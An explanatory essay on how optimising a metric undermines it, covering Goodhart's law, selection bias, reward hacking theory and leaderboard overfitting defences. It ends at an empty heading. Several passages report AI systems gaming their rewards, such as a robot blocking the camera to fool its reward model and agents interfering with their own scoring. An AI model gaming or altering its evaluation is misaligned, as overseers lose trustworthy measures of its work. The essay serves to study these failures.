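# How Optimising a Metric Destroys Its Value as an Independent Measure: Benchmark Overfitting, Reward Hacking and Self-Modifying Agents

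## What makes a score an independent measure

In machine learning, programs acquire a skill from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out. Researchers rarely observe the skill directly, so they rely on a score, such as the share of photographs that a program labels correctly. Companies use scores to decide which programs to release, researchers use them to compare methods, and some recent systems use them to decide which changes to their own code to keep. These uses all depend on a higher score being evidence of more skill. Trying to raise a score tends to weaken that evidence. Social scientists described this effect in the 1970s, and it is now usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

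### Targets, metrics and benchmarks

The *target* is what an evaluator wants to know or achieve. A driving examiner wants to know whether a learner will drive safely in the years ahead. A software company wants to know whether a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text and code) can fix real faults in its products. Neither can observe the answer directly, so each relies on a *metric*, or proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. The examiner counts the learner's mistakes on one drive, and the company counts how many known faults the model repairs well enough to pass automated checks.

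A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring procedure, which evaluators use to compare systems on equal terms. A school exam with its marking scheme is an everyday example. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes SWE-bench, a prominent software benchmark, as 2,294 problems from real issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A repair counts as correct if it passes the relevant project's tests.

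Developers usually divide their data into three portions. They fit the program to the *training data*, use the *validation data* to choose among the trained versions, and measure the chosen version on the *test data*. A team with 10,000 labelled photographs of birds might train on 8,000, use another 1,000 to choose between versions, and measure the chosen version once on the last 1,000. Those last photographs are a held-out set, because the team didn't use them for training or selection.

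*Optimisation pressure* is how hard a process selects for high values of the metric. An employer who hires the best interviewee out of two hundred applies more of it than one who hires the best out of three. A machine-learning team applies more by trying a thousand versions of a program instead of ten, or by training one version for longer against the same score.

### From monetary targets to examination grades

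The philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz came close to the idea in *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971), though he did not formulate a law. He discussed how people game systems, especially when the goals of a task are complex or subtle. A skilled person can then carry out the task in a way that serves their own ends and harms the assignment. Ravetz was concerned with the person doing the work, and his point applies to metrics only when somebody expresses the goal as a number.

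Goodhart's version came from central banking. He made the remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. His paper on the subject, later reprinted as Goodhart (1984) in *Problems of Monetary Management*, examined Britain's troubled experience with the approach to monetary management it had adopted in 1971. *Goodhart's law* (2018), his first-person account, explains the background. Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply as a step towards controlling inflation. Each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting the money in an economy) that had previously shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the other disturbances of 1973–74 could account for part of that, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns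 seemed most extreme for the aggregates the authorities had chosen as targets.

Goodhart remarked that a regular pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He calls this a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. His main explanation is that people have an incentive to change their behaviour once an authority starts using a number for control. McIntyre (2000) quotes a reference book on how this happened with money, where financial institutions could "easily devise new types of financial assets". Goodhart adds that the authorities have incentives too. After announcing a target, they may change their own conduct, or overlook manipulation by the firms they regulate, so that they can claim success.

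The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a related conclusion from evaluating social programmes. He presented a version of his paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974, a year before the Sydney conference, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell arguably came first. Campbell held that the more a social indicator is used in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more apt it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He called his evidence predominantly anecdotal, but took it seriously. In Texarkana, private contractors who taught disadvantaged children were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores, and they turned out to be teaching the answers to specific items on the final test. Police departments under pressure to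 raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved, offered burglars lighter sentences for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed.

Two decades later, Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, rendered Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern took the law from Hoskin in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on the audit of British universities, and gave it the wording most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more students and universities expect it.

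Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell make different claims. Goodhart's concerns a relationship between two quantities, such as a money aggregate and national income, which fails when a government uses one to influence the other. Strathern's concerns how well a measure distinguishes cases. Campbell's also covers harm to the activity being measured, such as policing or teaching. alexwlchan's blog post *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different* makes a similar distinction and quotes Cat Hicks's remark that people in the technology industry who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell. Manheim and Garrabrant suspect that writers have used the term "Goodhart's law" so broadly that its meaning is ambiguous, and they sort the failures it covers into four variants.

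### Independence as a matter of history

Suppose that a program would answer a proportion p of questions correctly over an endless supply of questions of one kind. On a finite test it will score S = p + e, where e is the error due to chance in which questions the test contains. The error is positive if those questions are easier than average for the program, and negative if they are harder.

Landgrebe and Smith set out the standard version in terms of mistakes. For a program f and n examples, each a question x with a correct answer y, the average penalty is

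R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x), y),

where ℓ is the penalty for answering f(x) when the correct answer is y. The quantity of interest is R(f), the expected penalty on a new example from the same source, and researchers use R̂(f) to estimate it. Training also works by making R̂(f) small, on the training data. The formula is the same in both uses. The difference lies in whether the developers settled on f before or after the examples could influence them.

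If they chose f before the test, its score is an unbiased estimate of p, meaning that the average score over many tests of the same kind would equal p. A single score may still be off by a point or two, but it is as likely to be too high as too low.

When developers test several programs and keep the one with the highest score, the error in the winner's score is positive on average, because a favourable error can help a program come first, just as being good can. Over many possible tests, the average highest score is at least as large as the average score of any one candidate, which equals that candidate's true performance. The average highest score is therefore at least as large as the true performance of the best candidate, which the winner's true performance cannot exceed. So on average the winning score is at least as high as the winner's true performance, and it is strictly higher whenever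 luck could have affected who won.

A metric is an *independent measure* of a system if the metric's errors played no part in choosing, training or modifying that system. The same test can therefore be independent for one system and overstate the performance of another. Independence depends on what the system's developers did, not on how carefully the test questions were written. A team that reads its test score, revises the system and tests again has begun to let the test's errors influence which version it keeps, even if it never trains on a test question.

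Campbell noted that officials in Chicago took elaborate precautions when counting votes and very few when taking the census, yet people distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes. Until recently, hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions, so nobody had much reason to corrupt it.

Even an independent score can be a poor guide to later performance. The argument above assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the tasks the program will later face. Landgrebe and Smith contend that this assumption always fails for human intelligence and its surroundings, and they use this claim as part of their argument that machines can never match general human intelligence. The assumption can fail even if they are wrong about machines. When a learner passes a driving test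 on a dry afternoon, the examiner has fair evidence of how the learner drives in those conditions, but knows less about how the same learner will cope with ice.

### The best of many guessers

The size of the selection effect is easy to calculate when the classifiers (programs that assign items to categories) have no skill. Suppose a set of them answers a test of 1,000 two-choice questions by guessing at random. Each has a true performance of 50%. The standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true value, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. A developer who knows nothing about how the classifiers work tests them all and keeps the one with the highest score.

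| Guessers tested | Expected score of the best one | Its expected score on 1,000 fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 50% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 56.1% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 57.7% | 50% |

The apparent gain comes entirely from picking the highest scorer, since there was no cheating, no faulty question and no leaked answer. A classifier chosen before testing would reach 56% by guessing only about once in 12,000 attempts, so that score would be strong evidence of skill. But 56% is an ordinary result for the best of 10,000 guessers. An outsider who doesn't know how many candidates the developer tried cannot tell from the score which case applies.

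In the table, the first hundred candidates add four points and the next 9,900 add only about two more, because the expected score of the best of k guessers is at most √(2 ln k) standard errors above the true value. A longer test shrinks the effect. With 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to half a point and the best of 100 guessers scores about 51.3%. With only 100 questions, the standard error is five points and the best of 100 would score above 62%.

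McIntyre likens Goodhart's law to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle because measuring a system usually disturbs it. The comparison fits the banks and the police departments, where people reacted to being measured, but not the guessers, which were the same before and after the test. Selection may have played a small part even in Goodhart's original case. Each central bank picked the aggregate with the steadiest record, and the steadiest of several short records is partly the result of luck, so the aggregate would have become somewhat less steady even if no bank or borrower had changed its habits. That effect alone would hardly explain the collapse Goodhart described.

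### A misleading score and a worsened system

In her sentence, Strathern does not say what happens to the thing being measured. But Campbell wrote that once teachers aim at test scores, the scores say less about how well pupils are educated, and the teaching itself suffers. Either effect can occur without the other, and evaluators need different comparisons to detect each one.

A score is *misleading* when a system's result on the test its developers optimised it for differs from its result on fresh tasks of the same kind. An evaluator can find this gap by giving the same system both tests. A system has *worsened* when it does less well on the target than before the optimisation. An evaluator can find this decline by giving the earlier and later versions the same independent test.

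The winner among the 10,000 guessers appears six points better than it is, but it is no better or worse than the other candidates. In ordinary practice, the system often improves even though its score is misleading. Suppose 100 classifiers differ in real skill, with a mean true accuracy of 70% and a standard deviation of three points. The best scorer on a 1,000-question test will get about 78%, then about 77% on fresh questions. The test score overstates the winner's accuracy by a point or so, but the developer has still found a classifier about seven points better than the average candidate. The slogan therefore does not mean that selecting on a score is useless.

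Campbell cites literature on Soviet industry that describes the opposite case. Before planners set quantitative production goals, the weight of a factory's output and the number of items it made were both useful measures of its productivity. A nail factory then made only its largest nails when its goal was set by weight, and its smallest when the goal was set by number. The reported tonnage could be accurate even while the factory made nails that builders did not need and neglected the ones they did.

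Testing the best guesser on a thousand new questions would correct the evaluator's estimate of its accuracy to about 50%. New questions would also reveal that training had damaged a program, but they would not repair it. The damage would remain until somebody retrained the program or restored an earlier version. If an agent rewrites itself, later versions can also inherit the damage.

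## Four ways a metric and its target come apart

Correcting a misleading score or repairing a worsened system requires some idea of how the metric and the target diverged. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. In their basic model, a regulator chooses among options without being able to observe the target, and accepts every option whose metric exceeds a threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation collapses the statistical relationship between the metric and the target. In the *regressional* variant, selecting for the metric also selects for its errors. In the *extremal* variant, selection reaches a range where the old relationship does not hold. In the *causal* variant, the regulator's own action breaks the relationship, and in the *adversarial* variant, another agent with different aims breaks it. Several of these often occur together.

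### Regressional Goodhart

The lucky guessers and the best of 100 classifiers are regressional cases. A simple model gives the size of the effect. Let the metric be U = V + X, where V is the target and X is an independent error. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with average 0. V is scaled so that its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 1, and X has variance s.

A target value v produces the score u only if the error happens to equal u − v. The probability density of v, given the score u, is therefore proportional to

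exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(u − v)²/(2s)).

Collecting the terms that contain v turns this into

exp(−((1 + s)/(2s)) × (v − u/(1 + s))²),

which is another bell curve, centred on u/(1 + s). So E[V | U = u] = u/(1 + s). When the error varies as much as the target does (s = 1), an option that scores 3 has an expected target value of 1.5. For the 100 classifiers, s is about 0.23, so about four-fifths of the winner's lead over the average should remain on fresh questions.

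*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule supplies the correction, while Manheim and Garrabrant write that nobody can avoid it. Both are right, since dividing the score by 1 + s corrects the evaluator's expectation but doesn't change the option's true value. The correction can also change which option to pick if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 3 with s = 1 is corrected to 1.5, while a score of 2 with s = 0.25 is corrected to 1.6. But if two candidates have the same score and error variance, only a further measurement with independent errors can show which was lucky.

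### Errors with heavy tails

In the normal model, a higher score always implies a higher expected target value. This result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Financial returns are a standard example.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that with such errors, selecting for an extreme score can achieve nothing. Their theorem assumes that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average. The error must be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed, which implies that when two errors add up to something enormous, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. Finally, the target's tail must be sufficiently lighter than the error's. The expected target value among options that score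 at least t then returns to the ordinary average as t increases:

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V].

The reason is that the distribution of errors determines the most likely way to reach a high score. With normal errors and s = 1, a target value of 5 plus an error of 5 is billions of times more likely than an average target value plus an error of 10, so high-scoring options tend to have both high target values and large errors. If the chance of an error above x instead falls in proportion to 1/x³, an error above 10 is only about eight times rarer than an error above 5, whereas a target value above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million draws. Nearly every option that scores 10 then has an ordinary target value and a huge error.

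The table compares the two kinds of error for a normally distributed target. The heavy-tailed error follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled so that both errors have variance 1.

| Options scoring at least | Expected target value, normal error | Expected target value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

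At moderate thresholds, an evaluator could hardly tell the two columns apart. With the heavy-tailed error, raising the threshold from 0 to 3 helps, but raising it from 3 to 10 removes most of the gain.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that the expected target value grows without bound as the threshold rises if the error X and the target value V are independent, X's tail falls faster than any exponential, and V has a finite average but no upper limit. This can fail if X and V are not independent. In one of their counterexamples, the error averages zero at every value of V and is never heavy-tailed, but it is large when V is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from options with V in that range, so the expected target value cannot rise much above 1, however high the threshold.

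The same weakness affects a common way of training language models, in which developers reward the model for high scores and penalise it for drifting from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues showed that when the metric's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high average reward for an arbitrarily small penalty. These policies produce an extreme-scoring answer very occasionally and are no more useful than the original model. Capping the metric prevents this, but causes another problem when the target is also heavy-tailed. For example, a capped reward does not train a share-trading program to take the largest gains and losses into account.

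### Extremal Goodhart

Extremal Goodhart can occur without noise. A developer might train a program to predict a drug's benefit from its dose, using records of doses up to 10 units. If the true benefit of a dose d is d − 0.01d², a straight line fits those records to within about 0.2. An optimiser that can search doses up to 200 will choose 200, where the line predicts a benefit of about 180 but the true value is −200. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *model insufficiency* and say that in machine learning it usually takes the form of underfitting, the use of too simple a formula. Their other subtype is a *change in regime*, in which the relationship was correct where people observed it but is different elsewhere. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure.

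*Embedded Agency* compares regressional cases to interpolation and extremal cases to extrapolation. Knowing the size of past errors is enough to correct a regressional score, but not to predict how the metric will behave in a range that nobody has observed. The remedies are to gather observations from the extreme range before relying on the metric there, or to limit how far the optimiser can go. Such limits can also reduce the reward achieved. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious rule for stopping training early in simulated environments. The rule always prevented the true reward from declining, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment.

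### Causal Goodhart

Causal Goodhart arises when the regulator changes something, rather than only choosing among options as in the earlier cases, and the change alters how the metric relates to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. A reward model is a program that learns from human judgements to score another program's answers. Informative answers tend to be both better and longer, so the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. Training another model to maximise that score then produces longer answers that are no better. Picking the longer answers from a set that people had already written would still help a little, because length in that set does reflect information.

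A metric can stop tracking its target even when the regulator has understood the system correctly. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a planner uses a correct model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and the windmills then slow the wind. In another, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests may both rise but agree less closely, because pupils no longer differ in a skill that used to affect both scores.

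To address a causal failure, the regulator has to find out what causes the metric to rise and act only through causes that also serve the goal. More data about the original correlation will not help. For answer length, a developer could compare answers of equal length, so that padding does not raise the score.

### Adversarial Goodhart

An email filter learns from past messages which words indicate spam. Once spammers discover this, they fill their messages with ordinary words, and the filter's errors become concentrated on the messages it was supposed to catch. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this situation, in which the spammers had their own aims before the filter existed, from *cobra effects*, in which the regulator creates the incentive. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money.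 Training a program to maximise a reward has the structure of a cobra effect, because the developer gives the program the goal of raising the metric and leaves it to find a way.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its results probably don't capture adversarial effects, because the models it studied in 2022 were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. It warns that its measured curves might no longer hold once models could do so. Later agents have interfered with their own scoring.

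No formula like u/(1 + s) can correct for an adversary, because such formulas assume a fixed error distribution and here the error depends on the rule the regulator adopts. An evaluator can keep the metric secret, change it often or put the measuring equipment out of the agent's reach. These precautions work only as long as they limit what the agent knows or can do.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

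Two groups of researchers asked which proxies could never mislead an optimiser. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. The program's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that a policy π can expect, with later rewards usually counting for less. Given a true reward with totals J₁ and a proxy with totals J₂, the pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

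J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, π scores higher on the proxy and π′ scores higher on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy reward cannot lower the true reward. The definition allows ties, so rewards can be unhackable even when two policies score equally on the proxy but differently on the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. It becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen, with certainty, is worth 1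 to the owner and 0 on the proxy, while cleaning only the attic, with probability one half, has an expected value of 0.5 on both, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The main theorem generalises this. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If the set of available policies is *open*, meaning that small adjustments are possible in every direction, some adjustment will raise the expected value of one reward and lower that of the other unless both increase in the same direction. So any unhackable pair must rank all policies identically, apart from the trivial case in which one reward values every policy equally. The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. It assumes nothing about how the environment responds or what route the optimiser takes. The result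 still holds for the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of policies nearly free of randomness, because both contain open sets. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is a useful unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward.

The condition is so restrictive because it covers every pair of policies, including pairs that no training run would encounter. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dish-washing robot that happens to solve climate change, which would score badly on its proxy and very well on the true reward. This possibility makes the proxy hackable, even though it is not a practical concern. They accept that a hackable proxy may never be hacked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which considers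 only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if optimising it fully leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy achieved. This definition is closer to what a developer wants to know, but whether a proxy counts as hackable depends on the choice of reference policy.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines proxies that measure some things correctly and leave others out. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but a constraint prevents all of them from rising together. The proxy includes only some of these attributes. If an optimiser maximises the proxy and settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

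One of their examples is a recommendation system whose true utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement only. As an illustration, suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so true utility is 16. If an optimiser raises revenue and engagement equally and lowers the other two equally, true utility reaches its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. The proxy is then 10 and can still rise. If no attribute can fall below zero, the proxy peaks at 14.1, when diversity and well-being are both zero. True utility is then also 14.1, below its starting value of 16.

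Their main theorem assumes that utility, proxy and constraint are continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes they cover. Optimising any fixed incomplete proxy will then eventually drive true utility below any chosen level if two further conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. When it doesn't hold, an optimiser can maximise at least one incomplete proxy without this collapse.

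Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found two ways to avoid this failure. If the optimiser can hold every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy rises by exactly as much as true utility. This is hard to do when the list of attributes is long and partly unknown. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement while the attributes still differ in how much they matter, provided the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to react. In the example, the person would revise the proxy or stop the system as the four attributes approached 5.

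### Cases that fit two variants or none

The taxonomy doesn't cover metrics that were invalid from the start. If the correct option on a multiple-choice reasoning test is always the longest, the test was never evidence of reasoning for a system that had noticed the pattern. There was no relationship for optimisation to destroy, and Laidlaw and colleagues' requirement of a correlation excludes such metrics too. The distinction matters in practice because fresh questions with the same flaw would reproduce the high score. A held-out set protects against selection on errors that vary between sets of questions, but this flaw is the same in every set.

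Regressional Goodhart fits the definition only loosely. In the normal model, the formula u/(1 + s) holds equally well before and after selection, because selection doesn't change how scores arise. But selection does weaken the correlation between score and target among the options that remain. At s = 1, it falls from 0.71 across all options to 0.31 among those that score at least 3. Goodhart was describing a more drastic change, in which banks and borrowers changed their behaviour.

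Other cases fit two variants. Manheim and Garrabrant note that a teacher who alters grades is a causal case if the teacher is the regulator, and an adversarial one if somebody else uses the grades to judge the teacher. Skalse and colleagues list an incident in which a robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the reward model. This is a cobra effect if the robot counts as an agent with a goal of its own, or a causal effect, the manipulation of a metric, if training is simply something the developer did. Either way, the remedy is to stop the robot's position from affecting the judgement.

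Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, report a case that is hard to classify for lack of evidence. They used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions and keeps versions that score well, on a set of difficult computing tasks. The pass rate on those tasks rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. When they added new tasks to the set, the optimised agent passed 54.5% and the original agent 56.8%. GEPA had expanded the instructions from 5 lines to 103, and these appeared to contain details of particular tasks. The failure is regressional if GEPA mostly kept versions that had been lucky, and causal if it wrote in details that helped only with the old tasks. The gap between the two agents could also be chance, because the published percentages fit 44 trials per agent, which would make the gap a single trial. Wang and colleagues work for a company that makes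 a competing method, which did better in the comparison.

### The objection that it is no law

Many metrics remain useful after years of optimisation, so it is not a law that optimising a metric makes it useless. Employers still learn something from examination results. Choosing the best of 100 classifiers does yield a better classifier, and researchers who checked heavily reused test sets found less damage than they had feared. Pan and colleagues (2022), whose work Skalse and colleagues describe, deliberately built flawed rewards for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five of them but not in the other four.

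This objection is correct if Strathern's sentence is taken literally. The formal results also support it, since they show optimisation causing harm under some assumptions and steady improvement under others. Strathern's claim therefore holds only under certain conditions, and how a particular metric fares depends on three things.

The first way depends on how the error, the gap between metric and goal, is distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising the metric is merely useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which law applies. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two public reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails, so the harm associated with heavy tails may be uncommon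 in current practice. Other researchers have nevertheless measured declines when training against reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models depend on the quality of the answers, which would violate the assumption that the two are independent.

A proxy's usefulness also depends on how heavily it is optimised. The recommendation system gains 4 points of true utility and then loses almost 6 while optimising the same proxy. Success under light optimisation is therefore weak evidence that a proxy will work under heavy optimisation. In the earlier table, an evaluator who had never accepted a score above 3 would have seen selection work under both kinds of error.

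Finally, it matters whether the optimiser can change the measurement. Someone who submits classifiers to a fixed test and sees only their percentage scores can exploit chance features of the test, but cannot change its questions or enlarge its errors. An agent that can modify the scoring program can make the error in its score as large as the program can record. We then cannot predict the error from the distribution of past errors or from good results under weaker optimisation.

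## Reusing the same test set

The lucky guessers all existed before anyone saw a score. In practice, each score influences what a developer tries next, perhaps hundreds of times, and other developers start from whichever published program did best. *Adaptive data analysis* is the study of this situation, in which the choice of analysis may depend on earlier results from the same data.

Suppose first that a team settles on k programs before seeing any scores on a test of n items. The probability that one program's score differs from its true performance by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that this happens to at least one of the k programs is at most k times as large:

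P(some error exceeds ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2ε²n).

If we hold this probability fixed and solve for ε, the error grows roughly as √((log k)/n), as slowly as for the guessers. Each time the number of programs doubles, the team needs about 3,500 more test items to keep the guaranteed error at one point, whether it goes from 10 programs to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000.

If later programs depend on earlier scores, the bound has to cover every program that the team might have tested. Mania, Miller and colleagues count these programs in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). A score on n items can take n + 1 values, so if a team responds to scores by a fixed rule, the k − 1 earlier scores can lead to up to (n + 1)^(k−1) different programs in round k. Replacing k with this number in the bound turns log k into roughly k log n, so the possible error grows as √(k/n), apart from a logarithmic factor.

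### A majority vote of random answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack whose error does grow at this rate. Imagine a competition with a test of 1,000 yes-or-no items. The organiser hides the answers but reports the score of each submission. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject can proceed as follows:

1. Submit 100 lists of random answers. Their scores scatter around 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 points.
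2. Reverse every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, so that a list with a score of 48% becomes one with a score of 52%. The 100 lists now average 51.3%.
3. For each item, take the answer that the majority of the lists give, and submit the result.

On any one item, each list is now right with a probability of 0.513. The number of correct votes averages 51.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5, so the majority vote has an expected test score of about 60%, compared with 54% for the best single list. On fresh items the lists are still guesses, so the majority vote scores 50%.

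For k lists and n items, the expected score is Φ(√(2k/(πn))), where Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. When k is much smaller than n, the expected score exceeds 50% by about √(k/n)/π.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | Either one on fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 79% | 50% |
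| 10,000 | 56.1% | 99% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt's own version discards the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them. With 100 lists, this lowers the expected score to about 57%, but the error still grows as √(k/n).

In this attack, only the last submission depends on earlier scores. The contestant wrote the first 100 lists in advance, and their scores are within a few points of the truth. The last list is one of 2^100 that the contestant could have assembled, because each random list could be either reversed or left as it was.

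A careful analyst can make the same mistake without intending an attack. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example had 10,000 measurements and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept the measurements whose correlation with the label was strong enough and had the same direction in both sets. From these, she picked the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training data and combined their votes into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the held-out set. Her error was to check individual measurements against the held-out set before using the same set to score the classifier. Cross-validation, which rotates the data between training and testing, would not have helped, because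 she would still have used the same data to choose the measurements and to score the classifier.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy places a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out set. The analyst can do anything with the training data, but can question the held-out set only through this program. Each question asks for an average, such as the accuracy of a classifier, and Thresholdout computes it on both sets. It then takes these steps:

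1. If the budget, a preset number of detected overfits, has run out, refuse to answer.
2. Otherwise compare the gap between the two averages with a threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, return the training average.
4. If it is above, return the held-out average plus random noise, reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.

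Suppose the threshold is 4 points, ignoring noise. If a classifier scores 80% on the training data and 79% on the held-out set, the analyst gets back 80%. She already had that figure, so she learns only that the held-out score is close to it. If a later version scores 86% on the training data and 79.5% on the held-out set, the gap exceeds the threshold, so she gets back about 79.5% and the budget falls by one.

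A single held-out example can shift an average over n examples by at most 1/n. Adding noise of a suitable size hides this shift, so replacing any one example would barely change the answers the analyst sees. Researchers first developed this property, called *differential privacy*, to protect personal records. It also limits overfitting, because the analyst cannot tailor a classifier to the examples in the set when the answers barely depend on any one of them. The protection holds whatever she does with the answers, so the proof needs no assumptions about how she chooses her next question.

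In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the measurements informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of overfits grows more slowly than n². This guarantee is much less useful at realistic sizes. With the constants in the proof, guaranteeing 1,000 answers within ten points of the truth, with 95% confidence and fewer than ten overfits, would require about 17 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues used less demanding settings in their experiments and said that the values in the proof were not meant to be applied directly.

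### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, is for competitions, where contestants mainly need to know their best result so far. It reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin.

Suppose the margin is one percentage point and a contestant's first submission gets 30.0% of the items wrong. The leaderboard shows 30%. The second gets 29.4% wrong, which is less than a point better, so the leaderboard still shows 30%. The third gets 28.7% wrong, and the leaderboard shows 29%, since the Ladder rounds to the nearest multiple of the margin. A fourth submission with 28.9% wrong leaves it at 29%. The contestant never learns the exact scores of the second and fourth submissions.

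A one-point margin allows only about 100 improvements, however many submissions there are. Everything the contestant learns about the test is therefore contained in a short record of when the improvements occurred and what the leaderboard then showed. Because there are few possible records, there are few possible submissions, and Blum and Hardt apply the bound for fixed questions to all of them. With a well-chosen margin, the error in the reported best score grows as the cube root of (log kn)/n, compared with √(k/n) when the organiser reports every score. No method can do better than about √((log k)/n).

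The Ladder also defeats the majority vote. Of 100 random lists, only about five would beat all the earlier ones even without a margin, so the contestant has very few useful lists to combine. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 items. When the leaderboard reported every score, the scores soon became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from the best of k random lists. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, and the rankings hardly changed. Both experiments replaced the fixed margin with one based on a statistical test of whether two submissions really differ. Blum and Hardt call this use of the test primarily heuristic, because the test assumes that the submissions don't depend on the data.

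The Ladder has known weaknesses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability that makes the leaderboard overfit severely when the test set is small. A contestant can also get more feedback by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test set must grow roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, but still concludes that something like the Ladder is unavoidable.

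### New tests for old classifiers

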